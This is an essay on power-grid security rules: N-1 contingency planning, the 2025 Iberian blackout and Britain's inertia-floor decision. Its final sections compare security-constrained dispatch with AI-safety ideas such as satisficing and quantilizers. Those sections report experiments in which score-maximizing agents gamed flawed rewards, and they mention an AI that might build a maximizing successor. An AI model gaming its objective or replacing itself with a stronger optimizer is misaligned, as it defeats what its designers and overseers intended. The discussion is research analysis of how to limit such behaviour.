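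The Spanish grid apparently complied with the N-1 rule on paper before the blackout of 28 April 2025. According to Power Peak Digest, the panel's factual report of October 2025 found no N-1 violations in operational planning. The classification section of the final report, reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), lists no breach of Europe's incident criteria before 12:32, and the earlier swings did not count as a breach. Even the overvoltage that led to the collapse in Spain did not formally count as a voltage incident, because voltage stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds and the criterion requires more than 30.

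Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It argued that several plants disconnected incorrectly, at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected, so the grid suffered several separate failures rather than one. It also said that it always assumes in its daily calculations that generators will meet their obligations, and that on April 28 many of them did not absorb reactive power as required.

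Red Eléctrica has an interest in this reading because it shifts the blame to plant owners. The panel's findings only partly support it. Many protection settings did differ from the requirements or from what the system needed, but the panel also listed the manually switched reactors, the narrow voltage margin and rules that did not require a fast response. If the later trips were a predictable result of the voltage after the transformer failed, the grid could not withstand that single failure in the state it was in. The N-1 rule would not have required operators to prepare for the later trips if they were independent faults. The evidence falls between these two cases. Spain passed a test on a model in which generators behaved better than the real ones, and an AI system's dispatch checked against the same model would have passed too.

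### What a contingency list leaves out

Operators cannot list every combination of failures that could occur. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion combinations of three. Operators therefore have to choose which failures to plan for, and under the N-1 rule they plan for single failures, on the principle that separate failures rarely coincide.

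The N-1 rule assumes that two pieces of equipment will rarely fail at once, which is reasonable if failures are independent. NERC found that a circuit above 200 kV was in an unplanned outage 0.28% of the time in 2024. If two such circuits failed independently, both would be out at once for about four minutes a year. But storms, fires and cold spells hit many pieces of equipment at once, so multiplying the two probabilities gives far too low an answer. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) used records of past outages to study which initial failures belong on a contingency list, and found that bad weather significantly increases outage rates and interacts with cascading. Standards deal with some common causes by naming them, as NERC's planning standard does for two lines on the same towers, but a wildfire that crosses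 several corridors is harder to define as a single contingency.

Faults in protection equipment can stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A relay with the wrong setting may sit harmlessly for years, then disconnect a healthy line when a nearby failure raises the current, so the grid loses two elements when the operator expected to lose one. NERC's rates imply about 370 incidents a year that begin with protection operating wrongly. On its severity scale, which reflects how many elements drop out and at what voltage, these incidents average nearly twice the score of those that begin with failed line equipment. NERC has widened its planning standard to cover more single points of failure in protection systems, which addresses part of the problem, but only if planners know where the weak points are. In Spain, investigators could not always identify them even afterwards. WattClarity's *Final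 Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's report on missing fault records, which left some generator trips unexplained.

Other models contain the right equipment but get its behaviour wrong, as with the Ohio line ratings of 2003 and the Spanish generators of 2025. Data centres are a newer example, because they can switch to their own backup supply when they detect a disturbance. In February 2025, a transmission fault in the eastern United States led data centres to drop 1,800 MW of demand, as Utility Dive reported from NERC's latest review. The American Public Power Association counts two such drops above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many above 100 MW. An operator studying the February fault would have had the line on its list but could still have missed most of the consequence. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging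 Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) acknowledges that current models do not portray such large loads accurately.

The data centres also show how operators can miss a risk when they rank possible losses by size. Operators look for the largest single loss, and no rooftop panel, wind turbine or server hall would appear near the top of the list. Yet a thousand small units with the same settings may respond to the same voltage dip at once, and the grid then loses them as if they were one large unit. Global Transmission describes wind, solar and battery plants that tripped during grid faults and caused large drops in output. Small generators disconnecting together also worsened the British outage of August 2019. The remedy is to require equipment to stay connected through ordinary disturbances, because an operator cannot hold enough margin to cover every inverter that shares a fault.

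### The long-run effect on a growing grid

The discussion so far has left out how the grid changes over decades, as owners upgrade it and customers use more power until the new capacity is full. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion until traffic grows. They asked how the N-1 rule affects blackouts after demand has grown to fill the added capacity.

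They used a test network of 118 buses, based on part of an American utility's system, and a simulation program called OPA. At each step the program raises average demand by 0.005%, which would be 1.8% a year if each step were a day, and varies demand randomly from place to place. It disconnects each line with a small probability. It then adjusts generation to respect the remaining limits, with a heavy penalty on cutting off customers. Any line that reaches its limit during this adjustment may also fail, and the program repeats the process until no more lines fail. Many steps produce no failures.

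The researchers compared two policies for upgrading lines. Under the N-1 policy, before every step, the program tests the loss of each of the ten lines whose failure would do the most harm and raises the limit of any other line that would overload. Under the alternative policy, the program raises the limits of lines only after they fail in a cascade that cuts off customers. Each run covered 50,000 steps, and the researchers took their statistics from the last 30,000, after the grid had settled into a steady pattern.

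Under the N-1 policy, customers still lost supply in 11.4% of steps. The largest cascades likely to occur cut off about 20% of demand. If damage is proportional to the power lost, which the researchers call a crude assumption, large cascades carried more than twice the risk of small ones. The alternative policy gave almost the same distribution of blackout sizes, except for more small blackouts. The N-1 grid had about four times as much line capacity per megawatt served, and its average line loading was 41% lower. Some of its lines ran at 10% of their limits and others at 95%.

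Changing the length of the list had a similar effect. Shortening it from ten contingencies to one led to many more small blackouts. Lengthening it from ten to fifty made blackouts somewhat less frequent and left more capacity idle, but hardly changed the distribution of blackout sizes. In this model, a stricter N-1 policy mainly prevents small blackouts, and large ones still happen.

This result is striking but easy to overstate. Every run included upgrades, so the comparison is between two ways of strengthening a grid and provides little evidence about having no rule. The N-1 policy also applied only to upgrades. When the program adjusted generation, it respected the limits of the lines in service but did not prepare for the next outage, whereas SCED does. The simulated grid therefore lacked the daily operating margin that makes up most of what control rooms do under the rule. The ten contingencies,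 chosen once at the start, are few for a network of this size. The model also leaves out voltage, protection faults and operators' mistakes, which contributed to all four blackouts described above.

The approach has some outside support. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) explains why a grid might settle near the point where large cascades become likely. It pays to load the grid more heavily while blackouts are rare, and owners upgrade it when blackouts become common. Ren and colleagues note that OPA roughly reproduces the distribution of blackout sizes in North America. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues later tested the program on a detailed model of the western grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. This evidence makes the general mechanism more believable, but it does not show how much a real N-1 rule, applied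 every few minutes to every important line, reduces the risk of the largest blackouts.

The mechanism still matters for the argument about cautious AI. A rule that sets a minimum will not by itself make the grid steadily safer if operators or markets use up each new margin, as FERC expected planners to use up a fixed allowance for cutting off customers.

### In defence of an incomplete rule

Supporters of probabilistic criteria would address these gaps by replacing the list with an estimate of total risk. Defenders of the N-1 rule can answer that its crudeness is useful, because an operator can check the rule within minutes, a neighbouring operator can repeat the calculation, and an auditor can establish months later whether the operator complied. A risk estimate depends on the probability of rare events and the cost of blackouts that have not happened, so a company that wanted to load its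 lines more heavily could usually find defensible numbers to justify doing so.

The three earlier blackouts support this answer. Investigators could conclude that FirstEnergy had not restored its margin in time and that E.ON Netz had not done the calculation, without first determining how likely a tree contact or a relay trip had been. Regulators can base enforcement on such findings. The list can also be extended after each failure, as NERC's was for protection systems, but a list extended this way usually won't prevent the first blackout of a new kind.

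Iberia is a harder case for the rule's defenders, because passing the check seems to have given false comfort. But a vaguer rule would not necessarily have done better. Spain's requirement for conventional plants to support voltage was itself loose. Plants had to match a reference 75% of the time, with no specified response speed and no financial consequence for missing the target. An operator could not safely rely on this in a security calculation. The panel recommended changes to generators' voltage control and protection settings and to the permitted voltage range. Regulators could turn all of these into requirements that can be tested at the plant before the operator includes them in its model.

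## How operators and regulators reduce safety margins

An operator that wants a smaller safety margin usually has to persuade a regulator that it would be enough. Britain has the best-documented recent case, because its operator must publish the estimated cost and risk of its frequency policy. The case was a dispute over inertia that ran from March 2025 to May 2026.

### Britain's minimum inertia

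On August 9, 2019, a short circuit on one overhead line in Britain led two large generators to disconnect when they should have kept running. Many small generators disconnected too. The grid's frequency fell from about 50 hertz (Hz) to 48.8 Hz, the level at which automatic equipment starts cutting off customers, and more than a million lost power. Ofgem, the energy regulator, traces a new duty to that outage in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). Each year the grid operator, now NESO, has to weigh the risk of large frequency deviations against the cost of preventing them, and Ofgem decides whether to approve the resulting policy.

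That policy includes a minimum level of inertia, which NESO measures in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), a unit of stored energy. When too few heavy machines are spinning, NESO pays gas plants to start and wind farms to reduce their output to make room. In NESO's 2025 cost model, running a gas plant at 250 MW costs £112.50 per megawatt-hour, plus £42.50 per megawatt-hour for the wind power it displaces, for a total of £38,750 an hour.

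Batteries can protect the frequency more cheaply. In a service called Dynamic Containment, they detect a fall in frequency and reach full output in about a second. A spinning machine begins to slow the fall at once, without measuring anything, while a battery depends on sensors and software and can run out of charge. Replacing inertia with batteries therefore makes the grid rely more on equipment responding correctly after a fault, as corrective security does.

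NESO's predecessor proposed the first cut in minimum inertia, from 140 to 120 GVA.s, in 2023. Ofgem approved it that June, but unexplained oscillations on the grid delayed the change, and the minimum did not reach 120 GVA.s until June 2024. By January 2025 the cut had saved more than £200 million, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), which compares actual costs with an estimate of costs under the old minimum.

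In March 2025 NESO proposed going down to 102. The number comes from a formula for how fast the frequency starts to fall after a sudden loss of supply:

rate of fall = P × 50 / (2E)

Here P is the lost power in gigawatts, E is the remaining inertia in GVA.s, and 50 is the normal frequency in hertz. The largest single loss NESO expects in the near future is 1.8 GW, from the Hinkley Point C nuclear station. Limiting the fall in frequency to 0.5 Hz per second after such a loss requires 90 GVA.s. The grid would also lose the failed unit's own inertia, about 12 GVA.s, so it has to start with about 102 GVA.s. A faster fall could trip small generators, though most now tolerate 1 Hz per second after a national programme to change their protection settings.

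NESO estimated that the lower floor would cut the yearly cost of controlling frequency by £96 million, from £266 million to £170 million. Replacing the lost inertia with more battery response would cost only about £22,000 a year. NESO also proposed to spend a little of the saving on extra protection, by raising the battery response it holds beyond what single failures require from 100 MW to 200 MW.

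### What the 1-in-23-year risk means

With the whole package in place, NESO expected the frequency to fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 23 years, a chance of about 4% in any year. Customers keep their supply until the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, which NESO expected about once in 30 years.

To get these figures, NESO calculates the largest sudden loss the grid could absorb in each half-hour of the year. It then adds up the yearly probabilities of the failures that would exceed that limit. The loss of any single generating unit adds nothing to the total, because NESO holds enough response to cover it. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from several units failing at almost the same time, which the plain N-1 rule doesn't cover.

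Such failures are rare, so the estimates can change a lot. In 2024 NESO assumed a large multiple failure would happen once in 20 years. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, it changed this to once in 1.3 years. The estimated risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, before any extra battery response, rose from 1 in 27 years to about 1 in 7, although NESO was protecting the grid in much the same way. The 100 MW of extra response it already held brought the risk to 1 in 13, and 200 MW brought it to 1 in 23.

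Figures that NESO published later show that the result depends mostly on the assumed rate of the very largest multiple failures, which would be too big for the grid to absorb. NESO assumed one every 30 years, or 0.033 a year. With 200 MW of extra response, the grid could absorb other large multiple failures 98.8% of the time. At 0.73 such failures a year, the remaining 1.2% adds about 0.009 events a year. The total is 0.042 events a year, or about 1 in 24 years, close to the published figure.

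To be cautious, NESO assumed that the very largest failures happen once in 30 years, although its own analysis of six years of events had put them at once in 272 years. With 272, the same calculation would give about 1 in 80 years instead of 1 in 23. The assumption errs in the safer direction, but it means the 1 in 23 figure mostly reflects how cautious NESO decided to be.

### Refusal and approval

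The industry panel that oversees Britain's security standard voted on the proposal on May 6, 2025, eight days after the Iberian blackout. Four members supported it and three abstained. One abstainer said the blackout had "played upon my mind", and another wanted a fundamental review of the model and its assumptions.

NESO listed only seven responses to its own consultation, from EDF, SSE Generation, four other organizations and one individual, so Ofgem held another. Of its 15 respondents, six supported the cut and nine opposed it. Regen (2025) reported that the supporters included the Electricity Storage Network, whose industry sells the battery response that would replace inertia. Critics objected that NESO planned to wait only five weeks between the two stages of the cut and had published too little about its modelling.

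Ofgem also hired Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde. His *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) supported the general approach and did not conclude that the cut would be too risky. But Bell could not tell from how NESO had presented its probabilities whether the 1-in-23 figure was right. NESO had published little evidence that its simulations matched real events. Its model also treated the whole country as a single point, although frequency briefly varies by location after a fault and protection equipment responds to local conditions. The consultancy Accenture, hired by NESO to review the work, checked only whether NESO had followed its own process, and Bell thought this added little.

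In December 2025 Ofgem declined to approve the proposal. It wrote in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) that NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions and had not justified the balance between cost and risk with numbers. It told NESO to resubmit by the end of March.

NESO responded in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) that the control room already used the same frequency model. A consultancy had rebuilt the simulations in different software and obtained the same results, which is good evidence against coding errors but does not show that the model matches the grid. To test that, NESO compared a simulation with the frequency recorded on March 14, 2025, when three units failed and the grid lost about 1.8 GW. The simulated and recorded curves were close.

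NESO also described its cautious assumptions. It assumed that the frequency was already low when a failure struck, and that batteries responded as slowly as their contracts allowed. A battery recorded in June 2025 responded faster. For the inertia of customers' equipment and small generators, NESO used a value lower than it had inferred from 95% of past events. As evidence that it could buy enough battery response, it cited two days in September 2025 when it had filled a requirement of more than 1,600 MW, compared with a monthly average of about 1,200 MW.

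The new plan was slower. NESO would lower the floor to 110 GVA.s and watch the grid for at least ten weeks, then do the same at 102 GVA.s. It could pause or reverse the change if the grid behaved unexpectedly. Ofgem approved the policy on May 28, 2026.

The approved version kept the same floor, extra 200 MW and 1-in-23 estimate as the one Ofgem had refused. NESO won approval by explaining its evidence better and moving more slowly. An operator that wanted an AI system to choose its dispatch could expect similar questions about where the model's numbers came from and how to undo the change.

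The trial matters because the comparisons with real events came from a grid with much more inertia. Inertia was 276 GVA.s in the March 2025 event, and 172 and 210 GVA.s in the two earlier events that NESO studied. NESO's criteria for moving on include at least one sharp fall in frequency at low inertia and 20 half-hour periods of operation in the new range. Those periods total only ten hours, but NESO can extend the trial to gain more experience.

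Ofgem reported the risk under the existing floor of 120 inconsistently, as 1 in 23 years in December and 1 in 7.3 years in May. Neither figure was for the policy then in force, which included 100 MW of extra battery response and carried a risk of about 1 in 13 years.

### After the approval

Under the approved timetable, the floor could not reach 102 before mid-August 2026. Ofgem had already agreed to let NESO skip its 2026 frequency report, so the next full review is due by April 1, 2027.

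Regulators have tightened the rules for the batteries that replace inertia. Providers can mark a battery as "disarmed" to avoid a penalty when it fails to respond. According to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026), a new rule penalizes providers that do this without an instruction from NESO.

NESO is also buying inertia from equipment that burns no fuel. Pattanaik (2026), in *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving*, reported contracts for six synchronous condensers, spinning machines that generate no power, and for two batteries with controls that help stabilize the grid. As more of this equipment enters service, NESO should need to start gas plants for their inertia less often, whatever minimum level of inertia it requires.

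NESO reported that inertia stayed above its minimum throughout 2024, but a critic on the industry site KeyFacts Energy argued that NESO regularly falls short. The dispute is hard to settle because NESO estimates national inertia instead of measuring it directly.

### Line ratings that follow the weather

One way American operators can gain capacity while still applying the N-1 rule in full is to change the line ratings it uses. Line owners have often set these ratings for a whole season or year by assuming a hot day. In Order 881, issued in December 2021, FERC required hourly ratings based on the forecast air temperature for transmission service in the next ten days. The ratings must also differ between day and night, because sunshine heats the line.

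The effect follows from a simple heat balance. The heat that a current produces in a line is proportional to the square of the current. The heat the line loses to the air is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature between them. Ignoring sunshine and changes in wind, this gives

rating ∝ √(highest safe line temperature − air temperature)

Suppose the line can safely reach 100°C and its owner has always assumed an air temperature of 40°C. On a 20°C day, the rating would rise by a factor of √(80/60), or about 15%. In the two-line city, the N-1 limit would go from 100 to 115 MW, and the hourly cost would fall from 300 to 285. On a 45°C day, the rating would fall by about 4%, so Order 881 also removes some capacity that was unsafe to use on such days.

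FERC set a deadline of July 12, 2025, but gave some operators more time to adapt their software. Most of the evidence on savings comes from estimates made before the rule took effect. Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, calculated that adjusting ratings for air temperature across MISO would have saved about $94 million in 2017 and $78 million in 2018.

Dynamic line ratings also account for wind and sunshine, using sensors or local forecasts. Order 881 requires ISOs to be able to accept such ratings but does not require line owners to provide them. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility in PJM, installed sensors on a congested pair of lines in 2022. Congestion costs there fell from more than $60 million in one winter to less than $2 million in the next. The sensors probably didn't cause the whole drop, because fuel prices and the weather also changed between the two winters.

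### Switching lines out of service

Operators can also relieve congestion by disconnecting a line. A weak line may reach its limit while stronger ones still have spare capacity, and operators cannot steer power away from it directly, but disconnecting a line can shift some of the flow to the stronger ones.

Suppose three lines connect the cheap power plants to the city. Power divides equally among them, but one line can carry only 50 MW, while the other two can carry 150 MW each. If a strong line fails, the weak line and the remaining strong one each carry half the flow, so the N-1 rule limits the total to 100 MW. If the operator disconnects the weak line in advance, the total can rise to 150 MW, because either strong line could carry that much alone if the other failed. With 200 MW of demand, the hourly cost falls from 300 to 250.

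Emily Fisher, Richard O'Neill and Michael Ferris showed in 2008 that choosing which lines to switch could reduce dispatch costs by 25% on a standard 118-bus test grid when contingency limits were ignored. In 2009 Kory Hedman and colleagues added the N-1 rule and still found savings, which in some cases were larger in percentage terms than those without the rule. Both studies used small, simplified grids, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an ISO would save.

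Switching removes some protection that the N-1 rule doesn't count. In the example, if a strong line fails after the operator has disconnected the weak one, the city depends on a single line until someone reconnects the weak line. Operators also need to study each switch before making it, as E.ON Netz's mistake in 2006 showed.

### The case for weighing likelihood and damage

Weather-based ratings and switching make better use of the grid within the N-1 rule. Advocates of probabilistic criteria want to change the rule itself. They define the risk of running the grid in a particular way as

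risk = Σₑ pₑDₑ

where pₑ is the probability of failure e, Dₑ is the damage it would do, and the sum covers all possible failures. The operator would then pay for more margin only while the reduction in risk was worth more than the margin cost.

Weather is a good argument for this. Bell cites research showing that faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times more frequent in storms and other adverse conditions than in normal weather, yet a plain N-1 rule requires the same protection in both. Britain's standard already makes some allowance for weather. If a double-circuit line fails, it normally permits a loss of up to 1,500 MW of supply, but in adverse weather operators should keep this to 300 MW if doing so costs little.

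Suppose the N-1 rule costs the two-line city $2,000 an hour, and a line failure without it would cause a blackout costing $4 million. If the chance of a line failure in a calm hour is 1 in 5,000, the expected damage is $800, so the margin costs more than it saves. In a storm that makes failures 1,000 times as likely, the expected damage is $800,000 an hour, and the city might want protection against losing both lines. An operator who set margins by expected damage would keep a smaller margin than N-1 requires on most days and a larger one on a few.

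NESO's figures allow a comparison on a real grid. Covering every single-unit loss is roughly an N-1 rule for supply, and NESO estimated what battery response beyond that would achieve with the floor at 102 GVA.s:

| Extra battery response | Extra cost per year | Risk of falling below 49.2 Hz | Risk of falling below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.61 million | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 29 years |
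| 200 MW | £3.23 million | 1 in 23 years | 1 in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84 million | 1 in 28 years | 1 in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45 million | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 32 years |

The first 200 MW costs about £34 million for each fall below 49.2 Hz that it prevents, and the next 100 MW costs about £200 million. NESO also considered extending its list of covered failures to network faults that disconnect a large generator and small ones nearby. That would cost only £278,000 a year, but it would reduce the risk only from 1 in 7.24 years to 1 in 7.26, so each event prevented would cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Without the probabilities, NESO could not have known that extending the list was poor value.

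The same table makes it unclear whether the 200 MW that NESO chose is worth its cost. That purchase reduces the risk of customers losing power only from 1 in 26 years to 1 in 30, at a cost of roughly £600 million for each such event prevented. The 2019 outage affected just over a million customers, most of them for less than an hour, so preventing a similar event would cost around £600 per customer affected. The purchase could still be worthwhile if some of these events would otherwise grow into a national collapse, or if it helps the battery market expand before Hinkley Point C opens, as NESO hopes. But NESO put no monetary value on lost supply. It called 200 MW the most balanced option because further purchases reduced the risk much less.

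GARPUR, a European research project that began in 2013, developed a fuller alternative to N-1. The operator would minimize total expected cost, including the cost of interruptions to customers, while keeping the probability of unacceptable outcomes below a cap. The operator could ignore rare contingencies only if their combined risk was small enough. Like risk-sensitive dispatch, this approach changes the objective as well as the limits.

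### Rare events and audits

The most serious objection is that data on rare events are poor. NESO's estimate for large multiple failures rose fifteenfold in a single revision. The cost of an interruption is also uncertain, because it depends on what customers were doing, whether they had an alternative and how long the power was off. In the two-line city, if a blackout cost $12 million instead of $4 million, the N-1 margin would be worth buying even in calm weather.

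The N-1 rule has these problems too. It also treats some failures as too unlikely to cover, but without stating a probability. Critics can at least challenge an explicit estimate, as Bell and several respondents did in Britain.

Probabilistic rules are also harder to audit, a problem British regulators have already faced. The security standard lists failures that must not cause unacceptable frequencies, but it also requires NESO to use its latest approved frequency report to decide which failures count. Bell could not tell whether the report replaces the list or adds to it. The standard also relies on the report to define how often large deviations may happen and how long they may last, but Bell found no clear definition in it. After a blackout, investigators might therefore be unable to say what NESO should have done.

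Even classifying a failure can be difficult. Suppose a short circuit disconnects two circuits on the same towers, the large power station they serve, and some small generators nearby. NESO told Bell that it would treat this as a network fault, which it has no duty to cover in full. Someone else could reasonably call it a simultaneous failure, or a single event that the standard requires NESO to withstand.

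NESO has suggested dropping these categories in a future policy and covering any loss up to a stated size. Analysts would use probabilities to choose the size, and the control room would then work to a fixed limit. An auditor could check whether NESO had held enough response for, say, a 2,000 MW loss without judging how likely that loss was.

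## Mild optimization compared with least-cost dispatch inside limits

Whether a regulator derives a safety limit from a list of failures or from probabilities, the dispatch program then searches for the cheapest point within it. Mild optimization would change that search but not the limits.

### Satisficing

The idea of settling for less than the best is much older than AI safety research. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option he likes best. Simon thought that people and firms more often set a standard for what is acceptable and take an option that meets it. In 1956 he named this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, may set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it.

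Simon was describing people with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. A dispatch program is much less limited in both ways within its own model, because it has every offer and can usually compute the cheapest combination. Simon later defined substantive rationality as behaviour suited to given goals "within the limits imposed by given conditions and constraints", which describes SCED almost exactly.

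Satisficing is a weak safety measure because it rules out poor answers but not extreme ones. In the two-line city, where the cheapest secure dispatch costs 300 an hour, a program told to accept anything up to 310 could still return that dispatch. GreaterWrong makes the same point about the AI that has to paint a car pink. If the standard is a 95% chance of success, a plan with a 99.999999% chance also meets it, however extreme its methods. A plan to build a second AI that maximizes might meet it too.

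### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the work, calls it a formalization of satisficing. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, which is a set of actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the total probability, and picks at random from those, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that the distribution includes.

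Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the best fraction q multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q and reduces the rest to zero, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do. It can't be negative, and the quantilizer's score may leave it out entirely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

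Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also showed that no other method scores better under the same guarantee. If a method chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, and that action carried all the harm, the method would break the guarantee. A method that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm can therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

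*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of this kind of error. A text generator has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scoring rule rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It overrates the third because it wrongly rewards one of that answer's features. A maximizer always gives the third answer, which is the worst. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give the third answer 20% of the time and the best answer 80% of the time, for an average quality of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the generator alone. But with q = 0.02, the quantilizer would also always give the worst answer.

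According to GreaterWrong, the main promise of a quantilizer is that it has less incentive than a satisficer to replace itself with a maximizer. A program that solves for plant outputs cannot rewrite itself or build a successor, so an ISO would be paying only for the quantilizer's bound on harm.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is relative to the trusted distribution, so if ordinary actions already do serious harm, it still allows ten times as much. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how designers specify this distribution, and that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

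The derivation also fails if c(a) can be negative, meaning that actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. A trusted distribution might look harmless on average only because a few very good actions make up for many bad ones. A quantilizer could discard the good ones and choose the bad ones ten times as often. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the trusted distribution carries a guarantee. Carey also showed that if hidden losses have a known maximum but hidden benefits do not, either copying or full optimization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

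Carey then ran experiments on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but its score depended on how far right it was. An agent trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the score-maximizing agent fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it earned points indefinitely.

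Quantilizers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. But on the car and pinball tasks, agents that imitated all the demonstrations did slightly better than the quantilizers. Quantilizing clearly beat imitation only for the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, although pinball was the task for which the theory offered a guarantee. For an ISO, imitation would mean continuing to dispatch plants as it does now.

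### A quantilizer in the two-line city

Suppose the trusted distribution for the two-line city is uniform over transfers of cheap power from 0 to 100 MW, the most the N-1 rule allows. With a transfer of T megawatts, the hourly cost is T × 1 + (200 − T) × 2 = 400 − T. SCED chooses T = 100, for a cost of 300. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the cheapest tenth of the distribution, transfers from 90 to 100 MW. Its average transfer is 95 MW and its average cost is 305, or 1.7% more than SCED's.

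| q | Transfers it picks from (MW) | Average hourly cost | Extra cost | Highest chance of a harm that has a 0.1% chance under the trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 350 | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 to 100 | 325 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 90 to 100 | 305 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99 to 100 | 300.5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| SCED | 100 | 300 | none | 100% |

The last column describes the worst case, in which the harm comes from the cheapest dispatches. If an undiscovered fault made any transfer above 99.9 MW dangerous, SCED would choose a dangerous transfer every time, and the quantilizer only once in a hundred runs. Neither would choose one if the fault instead affected transfers between 40 and 40.1 MW.

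One run in a hundred is often for a program that runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Sampling from the trusted distribution would hit the fault on about a quarter of days, while the quantilizer, choosing afresh each time, would hit it on about 94%.

Repeated runs also weaken the guarantee when harm depends on the sequence of choices, as when plants move up and down in a rhythm that sets off oscillations. The bound is then 100 times the harm under the trusted distribution for two runs and 1,000 times for three, and it soon becomes useless. If each run does separate harm, the bound on the day's total stays at ten times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, which amounts to assuming that the harms are separate. The random choices would also make plants change output even when nothing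 on the grid had changed, by about 3 MW per run in this example.

The extra cost of 1.7% also makes quantilizing look better than it should, because the example has only one choice to make. If an ISO ran ten separate copies of the city and quantilized their combined dispatch, the extra cost would be about 11%, since most random combinations mix high and low transfers and even the best tenth are mediocre. With a hundred cities it would be about 15%, nearly as much as picking at random. Quantilizing each of ten cities separately would keep the extra cost at 1.7%, but the bound on harms that depend on the combination would rise from ten times to ten billion times.

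An ISO could avoid the expense by building the trusted distribution from its own past dispatches, which it has some reason to trust, but this would add no new protection. SCED produced those dispatches, so most of them would be at exactly 100 MW whenever the two lines were the bottleneck. The quantilizer would then choose 100 MW as well.

### Limits, restraint and the errors each one catches

The N-1 rule shrinks the set of permitted dispatches to guard against a specified failure, and security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) then chooses the least-cost dispatch at the edge of that smaller set. A quantilizer keeps the whole set but does not always choose its most extreme point, to guard against unidentified errors in the objective or the model.

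An operator could get the same average cost with a fixed margin, by lowering the limit from 100 to 95 MW. If the line ratings are wrong and the true secure limit is 96 MW, the fixed margin keeps every dispatch safe, while the quantilizer exceeds 96 MW in 40% of runs. The fixed margin does worse if the danger lies in a narrow band that includes 95 MW, because the program's dispatch is within that band every time.

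Engineers usually know which conditions are more dangerous, which favours a fixed margin. For example, a heavily loaded line is normally riskier than a lightly loaded one. In Iberia, however, lightly loaded lines helped push the voltage up, so a wider margin on line flows could have made things worse. A quantilizer would have helped only if its trusted distribution had contained plenty of dispatches with better voltage control.

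Mild optimization also gives little protection against some faulty objectives. In the earlier case of a mistyped offer, suppose the distant plant's offer reads 1 when its true cost is 3. The city should then use only its own plant, at a true cost of 400 an hour. SCED instead sends 100 MW from the distant plant, which raises the true cost to 500, and the quantilizer lowers that only to 495. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) helps to explain the failure. If 5 of the 100 top-scoring options have false scores, a random pick among the 100 still earns, on average, at least 95% of the minimum score that they all appear to reach. With the mistyped offer, every option in the top tenth depends on the false price, so picking among them at random can't avoid the error. A simple check for implausible offers would help far more.

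### Whether dispatch is already approximate

An ISO might reply that it never runs a perfect optimizer anyway. The solver used to choose which plants to switch on normally stops once it finds a schedule that provably costs at most a small percentage more than the cheapest possible one. In real time, operators override the program when they see a reason to.

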